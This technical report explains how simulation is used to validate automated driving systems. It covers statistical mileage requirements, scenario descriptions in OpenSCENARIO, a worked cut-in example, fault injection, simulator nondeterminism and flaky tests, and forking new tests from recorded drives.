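# Simulation requirements for autonomous vehicle safety validation: controllability, parameterization, observability and reuse

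## Why driving software is tested in simulation, and what one test contains

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active, from steering and braking to deciding when to change lanes. Its developer has to show that it is acceptably safe before the public rides in vehicles that use it. Some of that work takes place on public roads and closed test tracks, but most takes place in simulation, where the driving software controls a virtual vehicle in virtual traffic. A simulation toolset consists of the simulator and the tools for writing, running, evaluating and storing tests.

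The practical case for simulation is that dangerous situations are rare on the road and nobody can responsibly stage them with real pedestrians. The statistical case starts from the number of miles a fleet would need to drive.

### How many road miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

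Suppose that a fleet drives n miles without a death, and let F be the true probability of a death in any one mile. The chance of n deathless miles is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for a very small F is almost exactly e^(−nF). The higher F is, the luckier a clean record would have to be. The 95% upper bound on F is the value at which that luck would have had a probability of only 5%:

e^(−nF) = 0.05, so nF = ln 20 ≈ 3, and F ≈ 3/n

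If cars drive n miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. This bound equals 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when n is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that no one dies during the test and shows only that the vehicles are no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for two harder tasks, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths.

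| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

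The last row also assumes 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Later papers sometimes mix the rows up. For example, *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (Abouelazm, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) gives 275 million miles as the distance needed to show that a vehicle is 20% safer than a human driver, but the RAND figure for that claim is about forty times larger.

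Road data now cover part of the table. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, reported 270 million autonomous miles in September 2026. The benchmark death rate has hardly changed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Far fewer miles are enough for frequent events. An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) counted 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million Waymo miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

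Developers still need another method despite these results. Waymo's vehicles drove these miles in service, after the decision to release them, and Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Miles driven by an old version of the software are also only indirect evidence about its successor. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers must supplement test driving with other methods, including simulation, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

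### The parts of a test

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) ranks test environments by how much control the tester has. Public roads rank last because the tester cannot control the surrounding traffic. A closed course allows more control, and a simulator allows the most, including over the map and the weather. However, a simulator needs a model for every part of the world it simulates.

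One example will serve throughout. A car drives along a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Another car, travelling at a constant 20 m/s, moves into its lane 25 m ahead.

The first car is the ego vehicle, the one that the system under test drives. The system under test may be the complete ADS or a part of it, such as the planning software. The simulator also needs a road, with its lanes, markings and signs, and other road users, here the car that cuts in. Two kinds of model connect the software to this simulated world. Sensor models convert ground truth, the true state of the simulated world, into what a camera or radar would deliver, which leaves out anything hidden behind a parked van. A vehicle model converts steering and braking commands into motion. Finally, the test needs a pass/fail criterion, a rule that a program can apply to the record of the run, such as "The ego vehicle does not touch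 the other car."

Time to collision (TTC) is a common measure of how urgent such a situation is, and many criteria use it. It is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their course and speed. For two vehicles in the same lane, TTC equals the gap divided by the closing speed. Here that is 25 m / (30 − 20) m/s = 2.5 s.

Whether the ego vehicle can avoid the crash by braking depends on its reaction time t, its deceleration b and the closing speed v. Let t = 0.75 s, b = 6 m/s² and v = 10 m/s. During the reaction time the gap shrinks by vt = 7.5 m. Once the brakes act, the gap goes on shrinking until the two speeds match, by a further v²/(2b) = 8.3 m. So

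gap needed = vt + v²/(2b) = 7.5 + 8.3 = 15.8 m

and the ego vehicle passes the test with 9.2 m to spare. The closest approach comes about 2.4 s after the cut-in.

The formula makes the simplifying assumptions that full braking force arrives at once and that the reaction time, t, is a given number. In a real ADS, the reaction time depends on how soon the perception software recognises the other car, how soon the planner treats it as a threat and how quickly the brakes respond. A simulation includes all three, and the engineer can check its result against the formula.

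It also shows when a test is unfair. With a gap of 8 m, even an instant reaction would fail, because braking alone takes 8.3 m. Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a vehicle fails a test it could not have passed within its nominal capabilities, and they found that many published methods for generating critical tests are prone to this error. Regulators use a similar calculation to set their limits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for such systems, lists TTC values above which a vehicle must avoid a collision after a cut-in. For vehicles with belted passengers, the values fit v/(2b) + 0.25 s, again with b = 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s that is about 1.1 s, or a gap of 11 m, at which the example system could not avoid a collision. The EU's timing differs somewhat from the example's, because the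 rule applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in, so part of the recognition can happen before the cut-in.

### Open and closed loop, software and hardware

In closed-loop testing, the simulated world responds to what the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes, the gap to another car changes, and so does the next camera image. In open-loop testing, the world does not respond, and the software usually processes a recorded drive. If the software would have braked earlier than the car that made the recording, the recorded images do not change to reflect that. Open-loop tests can therefore show whether the software detected the other car in time, but not whether it would have avoided a crash.

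Tests also differ in how much of the real system they include. Software-in-the-loop testing runs the driving code on ordinary computers. This makes it cheap to run thousands of tests, but they can miss delays that the vehicle's own control unit would add. In the cut-in, an extra 0.1 s of processing shortens the gap by a metre. Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the final software on the final hardware of a vehicle subsystem, with its inputs and outputs connected to the simulation. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing puts a real car, on a track or a test bed, into virtual surroundings.

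The terms "verification" and "validation" apply to both the driving system and the simulator. Engineers verify a driving system by checking it against its specified requirements, and validate it by establishing that it is safe in its intended use. For a simulation model, the European Commission uses "verification" to mean checking that the model complies with its own specification, and "validation" to mean determining how accurately it represents the real world for the tester's intended use. A simulator can pass verification but fail validation if, for example, its brake model implements the specified equations correctly but stops the car sooner than real brakes would.

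### From a description to something that can run

The situations a developer must test depend on the system's operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and traffic the developer designed it for. For example, tests of a motorway system should cover road curvature and rain, while tests of a system that parks cars in a garage should cover the building's layout but may not need to cover weather.

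Within the ODD, engineers describe situations at several levels of detail. The usual scheme comes from *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018), which derives it from what each stage of ISO 26262, the standard safety process for vehicle electronics, requires of a scenario. Experts looking for hazards need plain language, technical requirements call for ranges of values, and a repeatable test run by a machine needs formal data with a single value for every parameter. Because one format cannot meet all these needs, the paper proposes three.

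A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "on a motorway, a slower car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges, for instance a gap of 5 to 40 m and an ego speed of 20 to 35 m/s. It may also include probability distributions and conditions such as "the other car is slower than the ego vehicle". A concrete scenario picks one value for each parameter, for instance a gap of 25 m, an ego speed of 30 m/s and a speed of 20 m/s for the other car. Since the ranges are continuous, one logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones, and someone has to choose which to run.

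The term "concrete scenario" is ambiguous. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix whole trajectories from those that fix only attributes. The difference is clear in closed-loop tests, where the ego vehicle's path results from the test and no one can specify it beforehand.

A concrete scenario can run, but it is still not a test. The specification ISO/PAS 21448, which *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes as its starting point, defines a test case as a scenario together with pass/fail criteria. ISO 26262 is more demanding. As Menzel and colleagues summarise it, a test case specification needs:

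- a unique identifier
- a reference to the work product under test
- the preconditions and the system configuration
- the environmental conditions
- the input data, with their sequence in time
- the expected behaviour, with acceptable variations

They consider the input data the difficult part because the signals that reach a highly connected system must all describe the same situation.

### What a simulator has to be able to do

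A more disciplined way to decide which simulator features a safety argument needs is to start from the simulator's uses rather than its long list of features. *Requirements on Simulation Systems and Models Posed by a Criticality Analysis* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) does this for openPASS, an open-source traffic simulator. The work was part of a project involving the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and several German companies. The intended use was criticality analysis, a study of which circumstances make traffic dangerous and why, done before anyone designs a system.

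Most occlusion, where one object hides another, is harmless. For example, a hidden car on the far side of the road usually drives past. To find out which kinds of occlusion matter, an analyst needs many scenarios in which something is hidden and nothing happens, and must work out what they have in common. The simulator must therefore be able to search for scenarios with low as well as high criticality, log individual runs, and display several runs together for comparison.

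Neurohr and colleagues began with one general requirement, that the simulation can draw realistic concrete scenarios from a given class. This was too abstract to help a programmer, so they divided it into requirements for the simulation system, which executes the runs, and for the models, which determine how simulated things behave. They then listed what each of twelve urban scenarios needed, four at each of three intersections. For example, a scenario in which a cyclist may ride across a pedestrian crossing without dismounting requires a bicycle model in which the cyclist dismounts with a realistic probability.

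They recorded a requirement only the first time it came up, and expected new ones to stop appearing as they added scenarios. The three intersections produced 22, 11 and 8 new requirements, but four of the last eight came from the final scenario, which introduced an ambulance. A list built this way can miss requirements that its scenarios don't involve.

Ten further requirements did not depend on any scenario, and openPASS met them unevenly. It could run batches of simulations without a graphical interface and could calculate TTC. With added tools it could vary traffic parameters, but not the geometry of the road. It could not return to an earlier point in a run and continue from there, or run several simulations in parallel. It could represent weather, but its models of sensors, vehicles and drivers did not use it.

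A toolset that produces safety evidence must also support other uses, including judging a release and explaining a failure. This report sorts the toolset's requirements into four groups, which are not taken from any standard. Controllability means that engineers can set up a chosen situation, start it from a chosen moment and repeat it exactly. Parameterization means that they can turn that situation into many variants and run them in bulk. Observability means that the toolset records each run in enough detail for engineers to judge the outcome and trace a failure to its cause. Reuse means that scenarios, models and results remain usable when the driving software, the simulator or the project changes.

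## Controllability: setting up a situation and making it repeat exactly

Three numbers defined the cut-in in the previous section: an ego speed of 30 m/s, a speed of 20 m/s for the other car and a gap of 25 m. A simulator needs many more values to run the test. Every road user needs an initial position, lane and speed. The ego vehicle also gets a route but no trajectory, because the test is meant to show how it drives. The other road users need instructions about what to do and when. Weather, daylight and traffic lights need settings. Some tests add faults, such as a camera that stops delivering images or delays in the messages between components. The tester also has to control the simulator's clock, which determines how far the simulated world advances before the driving software can respond.

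It is easy to overlook a setting that must be fixed for a test to repeat. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to make tests repeat in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. They had to fix the initial state of the traffic lights and the length of each phase, the random seed of the program that drives the background traffic, and the type of every other car, because CARLA otherwise picks a car of random shape and size each time it places one.

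A setting may also do less than its name suggests. OpenSCENARIO XML, a widely used scenario file format from the standards organisation ASAM, has elements for weather but, according to ASAM's *Introduction* to the format, does not specify how a simulator should interpret them. A simulator may darken the camera image when it rains without making the road slippery, in which case the test covers perception in rain but not braking on a wet road.

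### The cut-in as a trigger and an action

An OpenSCENARIO XML file organises a scenario as a storyboard, whose opening part sets the initial positions and speeds. ASAM's *7.2 Storyboard and entities* specifies that this part cannot contain conditional behaviour, so anything that depends on a condition belongs in a story. A story consists of acts, which contain events, and each event pairs an action with a trigger.

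Suppose that the lane change takes 2 s and that the gap should be 25 m when it ends. At a closing speed of 10 m/s the gap shrinks by 20 m during the manoeuvre, so the other car has to start moving over at 45 m. The event looks like this:

```xml
<Event name="CutIn" priority="override">
  <Action name="MoveIntoEgoLane">
    <PrivateAction><LateralAction><LaneChangeAction>
      <LaneChangeActionDynamics dynamicsShape="sinusoidal"
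          dynamicsDimension="time" value="2.0"/>
      <LaneChangeTarget>
        <RelativeTargetLane entityRef="Ego" value="0"/>
      </LaneChangeTarget>
    </LaneChangeAction></LateralAction></PrivateAction>
  </Action>
  <StartTrigger><ConditionGroup>
    <Condition name="GapBelow45m" delay="0" conditionEdge="none">
      <ByEntityCondition>
        <TriggeringEntities triggeringEntitiesRule="any">
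          <EntityRef entityRef="Ego"/>
        </TriggeringEntities>
        <EntityCondition>
          <RelativeDistanceCondition entityRef="OtherCar"
              relativeDistanceType="longitudinal"
              freespace="true" rule="lessThan" value="45"/>
        </EntityCondition>
      </ByEntityCondition>
    </Condition>
  </ConditionGroup></StartTrigger>
</Event>
```

The action is a lane change into the ego vehicle's lane (an offset of 0 lanes from it). The simulator checks the trigger condition at every time step, and the `freespace` setting makes the condition measure the gap from bumper to bumper. With a step of 0.05 s, the gap shrinks by half a metre between checks, so the lane change starts when the gap is between 44.5 and 45 m.

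The storyboard also needs a stop trigger, because without one it never ends. If the ego vehicle is cautious and never comes within 45 m of the other car, the cut-in doesn't happen and a time limit ends the run. The tester should count that run as invalid, not as a pass.

### When the ego vehicle arrives early or late

The simplest way to script the other car is to fix the time of each action. For example, it starts 125 m ahead, begins its lane change at 8 s and completes it at 10 s. If the ego vehicle holds 30 m/s, the gap is exactly 25 m when the lane change ends. But the tester does not control the ego vehicle's speed, and a new version of the software may drive slightly faster or slower than the last, which would change the gap.

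The table shows the gap and the TTC at the end of the lane change for three ego speeds, assuming the ego vehicle does not brake before then.

| What starts the lane change | Ego at 28 m/s | Ego at 30 m/s | Ego at 32 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock, at 8 s | 45 m, 5.6 s | 25 m, 2.5 s | 5 m, 0.4 s |
| A gap of 45 m | 29 m, 3.6 s | 25 m, 2.5 s | 21 m, 1.8 s |
| A TTC of 4.5 s | 20 m, 2.5 s | 25 m, 2.5 s | 30 m, 2.5 s |

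With the timetable, the test becomes harmless if the ego vehicle drives 2 m/s slower. If it drives 2 m/s faster, it cannot pass the test, because braking alone would take 12 m. If it drives slightly faster still, it is already alongside or past the other car. An engineer who compared two software versions this way would be comparing their results in different situations.

Triggers relative to the ego vehicle largely solve the problem, but the tester has to choose which quantity to hold constant. With a distance trigger, the urgency varies with speed, while with a TTC trigger the urgency stays constant and the gap varies. ScenarioRunner's *OpenSCENARIO Support* page lists distance, TTC and time headway (the time the ego vehicle needs to cover the gap) among the conditions that CARLA's scenario tool can evaluate. None of them fully fixes the outcome, because the ego vehicle may react during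 the lane change. The 25 m gap is therefore a target, and the tester has to read the actual value from the record of the run.

*Paracosm* (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea in a programming framework. Each road user is an object that receives streams of data, such as another car's position, and updates itself at fixed time steps. In the paper's example, a pedestrian waits at the kerb until the car is within a set distance, then crosses at a set speed. The test also checks that the ego vehicle has covered a minimum distance, because a car that never moved would also avoid hitting the pedestrian.

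After the trigger fires, a scripted road user still follows its script whatever happens. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for the cut-in, a scripted car behind it may cause a collision that a human driver would probably have avoided. Replays of recorded drives have the same weakness. Reactive traffic models remove it by calculating each road user's next move from the current situation, so the car behind brakes too. However, they give the tester less control. A reactive car in the adjacent lane may not cut in when the ego vehicle is approaching, so the tester may have to run many simulations to get a few cut-ins. The model may also misrepresent how people drive, in ways that are harder to spot than an error in a script.

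A sensible compromise for a test like this one is to script the car that creates the danger, trigger its manoeuvre relative to the ego vehicle, and let the surrounding traffic react. The scripted manoeuvre must still be one the ego vehicle can handle, or the test will produce a false rejection.

### The cut-in as constraints

In OpenSCENARIO XML the engineer had to calculate the 45 m. OpenSCENARIO DSL, a separate language from ASAM, lets the engineer state the desired result and leaves the calculation to a tool. In simplified form:

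```
scenario cut_in_ahead:
    ego: vehicle
    other: vehicle

    do serial:
        approach: parallel(duration: [5s..12s]):
            ego.drive() with:
                lane(1)
                speed(108kph)
            other.drive() with:
                lane(2)
                speed(72kph)
        cut_in: parallel(duration: 2s):
            ego.drive()
            other.drive() with:
                speed(72kph)
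                lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
                position(distance: 25m, ahead_of: ego, at: end)
```

The conditions don't specify the cars' starting positions or when the lane change begins. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy all the conditions at once, has to find them. If the approach lasts T seconds, the initial gap must be 45 + 10T metres to match the two speeds and the final gap. Every T from 5 to 12 s gives a valid scenario, with initial gaps from 95 to 165 m.

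The road's length also limits the scenario. The ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s during the approach and the lane change, so on a straight 250 m stretch the approach can last at most 6.3 s. A 200 m stretch is too short, because even the shortest approach and the lane change together need 210 m. The tool must then choose another road or report that the constraints contradict each other. ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction* warns that fixing a speed and a duration also fixes the distance, so a third value chosen independently can make the scenario infeasible.

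Besides finding numbers, a tool typically has to choose a place on the map and an order of manoeuvres, plan a trajectory that a real car could follow, run it, and check that the run satisfied the constraints. The check is needed because the solver can only predict the ego vehicle's behaviour. In this example, the `speed(108kph)` line for the ego vehicle is an assumption about software that will make its own decisions. The other car may also fall short of its targets. ASAM's *8.8 Movement actions* requires road users to get as close to the target values as their physical limits allow, and permits the remaining difference to depend on the simulator.

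The language is declarative, so a scenario defines which runs count as correct but not how to produce them. ASAM's *7.6 Semantics* states that the standard does not define how a tool chooses the next step. Two tools can therefore produce different but correct cut-ins from the same file. To make a test repeatable, the engineer has to save both the constraints and the concrete values the solver chose.

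Scenic is a research language with a similar purpose. Abouelazm and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic programming language in which the user combines random distributions with constraints. A simple way to generate scenarios is to draw values at random and discard every draw that violates a constraint, but this is slow when the constraints are tight and few draws survive. Both constraint languages save work compared with XML when an engineer wants many different cut-ins, but XML is more direct for one exact cut-in. ASAM describes "predictable, highly precise scenarios" as the XML format's primary use.

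### Injecting a fault

So far all the equipment has worked. Li and colleagues call these nominal conditions, which also include clear road markings and other drivers who obey the rules. To test how the system copes when something breaks, engineers use fault injection, which means causing a chosen failure on purpose. A camera dropout during the cut-in could go as follows:

1. Run the cut-in without a fault, as a baseline. In the simplified calculation the ego vehicle stays 9.2 m clear of the other car.
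2. Define the fault exactly: the forward camera delivers no images for 0.5 s, starting when the gap reaches 25 m.
3. Tie the start to an event in the scenario and measure the duration in simulated time, so that the fault hits the same moment in every run.
4. Block the images between the sensor model and the driving software. The software under test then needs no modification.
5. Run the test and confirm from the record that the images stopped at the planned moment.
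6. Compare the run with the baseline, and repeat with longer dropouts until the vehicle fails.

According to the formula from the previous section, if the dropout delays recognition of the other car by 0.5 s, the gap shrinks by a further 5 m and 4.2 m remain. If the software then needs another 0.3 s to find the car again, only 1.2 m remain. The vehicle can tolerate a total delay of at most about 0.9 s. A vehicle that also tracks the car by radar may lose no time, and a main purpose of the test is to show whether it loses any.

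The type of fault matters as much as its length. Software can easily notice that images have stopped arriving. A camera that keeps sending its last image is more dangerous, because the image looks valid and shows the other car still in its own lane. Each type of fault needs its own test, including delay faults, in which every image is correct but arrives late.

### Why the same test can give different results

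A simulation is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Engineers depend on this daily to tell whether a software change caused a test to fail, and to reproduce the failure so they can fix it. Software developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nothing has changed.

Simulators use random numbers for pedestrians, traffic and sensor noise. A formula generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. If the whole simulator shares one seed, adding a pedestrian that draws an extra number changes the values that everything after it draws. Giving each component its own seed avoids this.

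Game engines often vary the time step with the computer's speed to keep the picture smooth. The physics then changes with the computer's load, so a test needs a fixed step. It also needs what CARLA calls synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driving software before it advances. Without it, a braking command can arrive a step late on a busy computer, and in the cut-in each 0.05 s step of delay uses up half a metre. Parts of the driving software that read the real clock cause a similar problem. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) gives the example of a slow machine that needs 10 s to simulate one second and a fast one that needs 2 s. A timer that runs on real time would go off at different simulated times on the two machines.

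Even with a fixed time step, the order of calculations can change between runs, because modern programs split their work into parallel threads and the operating system's scheduling can vary. If two messages arrive in a different order, the planner may use an older position for the other car.

Order affects plain arithmetic too, because computers round after every operation. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, point out that the same operations in the same order always produce the same error, although people often blame rounding itself for differences between runs. Results can vary between runs when a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers in whatever order its parallel units finish. A difference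 in the sixteenth decimal place is harmless until it changes a decision, such as whether a car yields at a junction, after which the two runs diverge.

### How large the differences are

Chance and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints at a T-junction without any driving software, so any variation had to come from the simulator or the computer. They ran each of six tests 1,000 times with a fixed step of 0.05 s, while other programs put an artificial load of up to 95% on the processors. At each moment they calculated the standard deviation of every road user's position across the runs, and they reported the largest value. Their tolerance was 1 cm.

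| Road users | Largest standard deviation | The same, with load at 75% or less and nothing after a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, whom one car hits | 59 cm | practically 0 |
| Two pedestrians, colliding or not | practically 0 | practically 0 |

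Collisions reduced repeatability the most. In one test, a car not involved in the collision began to deviate about 5 s later. Chance and colleagues therefore advise engineers to consider ending a run at the first collision. This keeps unreliable data out of the results, but it means the simulator cannot reliably show later events, such as a second impact. The engine's own options for more deterministic behaviour did not help significantly.

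Their preliminary trials also show why a few repeats can mislead. Of 1,000 runs, 997 were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, an engineer who repeats a test 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation.

Differences of centimetres between runs matter only if they change a test's verdict, and Amini and colleagues examined how often that happens. They combined two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG, with four driving systems in five set-ups, and generated 1,000 random tests for each set-up (100 for the slowest). They ran every test ten times, with fixed seeds and both simulators in synchronous mode. They called a test soft flaky if a measured value, such as the smallest distance to another car, varied between runs, and hard flaky if it passed at least once and failed at least once.

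In four of the five set-ups, at least 6% of tests were hard flaky for at least one requirement. For keeping a distance from other vehicles, the rate was between 4% and 6% with the three driving systems in CARLA and 74% with BeamNG's own driver. These rates depend on the driving system and the scenario as well as the simulator. In CARLA, 40% of the lane-keeping tests were hard flaky with Transfuser, a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands, but about 1% were with Pylot, which has separate modules and a conventional controller. In BeamNG, the lane-keeping rate was about two thirds in a small town with other traffic and 1% when the same driver was alone on a single-lane road.

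Simply discarding flaky tests would be a mistake. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 of them and found only one that broke the laws of physics, a run in which the streets disappeared. The others showed unstable control or ordinary driving with different outcomes, and some may have exposed real faults in the software. They also found that a search detected more failures when it ran each test ten times and kept the worst result than when it ran each test once. Part of that advantage comes from running ten times as many simulations.

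Osikowicz and colleagues independently found many flaky tests in CARLA too. They split CARLA's public benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran each one ten times with TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser. In 40 scenarios (31%), the number or type of violations changed between runs. At one four-way stop, the ego vehicle drove through safely in one run, got stuck in another, hit a car in a third, and hit both the car and a motorcycle in a fourth. In the flakiest scenario, the ego vehicle drove straight through a street barrier because of a bug. The driving looked the same in every run, but the simulator counted anywhere from zero to five collisions.

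They attribute the variation to the simulator because TransFuser++ ran with fixed weights and controlled randomness, although they did not test the driving system separately. They also used an old version of CARLA, and note that newer releases are claimed to be more deterministic. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, each of the 200 scenarios produced the same result and the same trajectories in all ten runs, once they explicitly reset the environment before each run. This shows that a closed-loop driving simulator can be fully deterministic. The two simulators can't be ranked from this experiment, because MetaDrive's scenarios were simpler, with no pedestrians or cyclists, and a different system drove the car.

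### A deterministic simulator is not a deterministic driving system

Test results can vary even in a perfectly repeatable simulator if the software under test is not deterministic. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) compares three systems, none of them a car, whose results varied for different reasons. An industrial lift controller ran in a deterministic simulator but used a randomised algorithm to assign lifts. A small mobile robot varied mainly because of its simulator and the software that passes messages between its components. A robot arm varied because its neural network turns random noise into movements.

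When repeated runs of a driving test differ, two checks can separate the possible causes. The first replaces the driving software with a scripted car, as Chance and colleagues did, and repeats the run. If the positions still differ between runs, the variation comes from the simulator or the computer. The second feeds the same recorded sensor data to the driving software twice, with the same timing. If the commands differ, the variation comes from the software.

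To find bugs, engineers should make both as deterministic as they can. Where randomness remains, they need statistics even for debugging. Valle and colleagues shorten a failing test by removing parts of it for as long as the failure remains, and they run each shortened version repeatedly to check for the failure. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out events that added random variation without contributing to the failure.

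Forcing every run to repeat exactly can hide behavior that matters for safety. If the driving software in a real car behaves differently depending on thread timing, a run with fixed timing shows only one way the car might behave. The same applies to a pedestrian model that is random by design to represent differences in how people behave. In hardware-in-the-loop tests, the real control unit usually runs on its own clock, so the tester can do little to make runs repeat exactly. In all these cases, testers should repeat the test and report the spread of results.

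Repeating a scenario more times gives a tighter bound on its failure probability. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. Ten runs are enough to expose a very flaky test, but if all ten pass, the failure probability could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper bound below 1% takes about 300 consecutive passes.

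*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, in which the same test runs on two simulators and the results they agree on get more weight. This can filter out some flaky results, but the simulators may also disagree because their models differ, or agree because they share an error.

Measured values give more information than pass/fail verdicts. When a cut-in test passes in all 50 runs, the next run will probably pass too if the smallest gap in each run stayed between 8 and 10 m, but it may fail if that gap ranged from 0.2 to 10 m.

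## Forking: starting new tests from a recorded drive

A fork is a new test that starts at a chosen moment of a drive, either simulated or recorded by a real vehicle on the road, and changes something from then on. A recorded drive, or log, contains details that few engineers would think to script, such as a car that drifts within its lane for a while before it cuts in.

Forks have two main uses. When a safety driver takes over during a road test, engineers can use a fork to estimate what the software would have done if the driver had not intervened. They can also use a fork to make an observed event harder, for example by shortening the gap in a cut-in that the vehicle handled easily.

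### From the log to a new run

The engineer first chooses where to fork the recording. The fork has to come before the decision under study, but an earlier fork gives the run more time to drift from the recording. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) uses forks to find failures that a better planner could have avoided. It restarts the simulation one minimum reaction time before the failure. If the failure occurs at step n, the minimum reaction time is ρ and each step lasts Δt, the run restarts at step n − ρ/Δt, with ρ/Δt rounded up. For a reaction time of 0.75 s and steps of 0.05 s, the run restarts 15 steps before the failure.

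The toolset then restores the position, speed and acceleration of every road user, the phase of every traffic light, and the ego vehicle's steering angle and brake pressure. If the original drive was simulated, the toolset also restores the random number generators.

The driving software also has a state, which includes its tracker's memory of other objects and its planner's current plan and running timers. The tracker follows objects from one image to the next and typically estimates another car's speed from that car's earlier positions. If the software starts with an empty memory, the tracker treats the other car as new and needs several images to estimate how it is moving.

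Loading a saved snapshot of the software's memory restores all this exactly, but a new software version may not be able to read an old snapshot. The alternative is to start the software several seconds before the fork and feed it the recorded sensor data while the ego vehicle follows its recorded path, so that the software rebuilds its state. This also works with new versions, although the rebuilt state may differ slightly from the original.

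Next, the engineer changes one thing, such as the software version or the other car's manoeuvre, lets the run continue and compares it with the original. Changing several things at once would leave the cause of any difference unclear. An unchanged fork is also useful as a control. If the control differs from the recording by more than repeated runs usually differ from each other, a difference in the changed run may not be due to the change.

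### Making the recorded cut-in harder

Suppose a test vehicle recorded the cut-in from the previous sections. The other car began to move over at a gap of 45 m and finished at 25 m, and the ego vehicle braked and stayed 9.2 m clear. The engineer wants to know what happens at a gap of 12 m.

Moving the other car 13 m closer at the fork would spoil the test. If images arrive every 0.1 s, the car would appear to move at 130 m/s between two images, and the tracker might discard the measurement or treat the car as a new object. It is better to fork when the lane change began and keep the other car in its own lane for another 1.3 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the lane change then begins with the cars 32 m apart and ends with them 12 m apart, and the recording before the fork is unchanged.

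With the same reaction time of 0.75 s after the lane change and the same deceleration of 6 m/s²:

gap left when braking starts = 12 − 10 × 0.75 = 4.5 m

closing speed at impact = √(10² − 2 × 6 × 4.5) = √46 ≈ 6.8 m/s

The ego vehicle hits the other car about 1.3 s after the lane change ends, by which time braking has removed only a third of the closing speed. It would have had to react within 0.37 s to avoid the crash by braking. The test is still fair by the EU's standard, provided the other car was visible for long enough beforehand, because the TTC of 1.2 s is just above the limit of about 1.1 s.

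Whether such a failure counts as avoidable can depend on the moment the run restarts from. One reaction time before the impact, the gap is 6.6 m and even instant braking would need 8.3 m, so no planner restarted there can avoid the crash by braking. If the run restarts at the end of the lane change, a planner that reacts in 0.3 s stops closing the gap with 0.7 m to spare.

### After a safety driver takes over

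*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo simulates what would have happened if the human driver had not taken over. The simulator gives the driving software the recorded sensor data and the vehicle's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the takeover, then calculates how the vehicle would have moved. Waymo then checks whether the simulated vehicle overlaps the recorded positions of other road users.

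An overlap in simulation does not always mean that the cars would have collided on the road. In their example, the software starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian will not cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the car behind never has to slow down. In the simulation, the ego vehicle keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

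When an overlap occurs, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded path with one from a model of human collision avoidance. The modeled road user brakes or swerves after a response time, within human limits. The published results use one fixed response for each situation, although real drivers' responses vary. Because Waymo applies the model only after an overlap, this method can also miss a collision that another driver's changed response would have caused.

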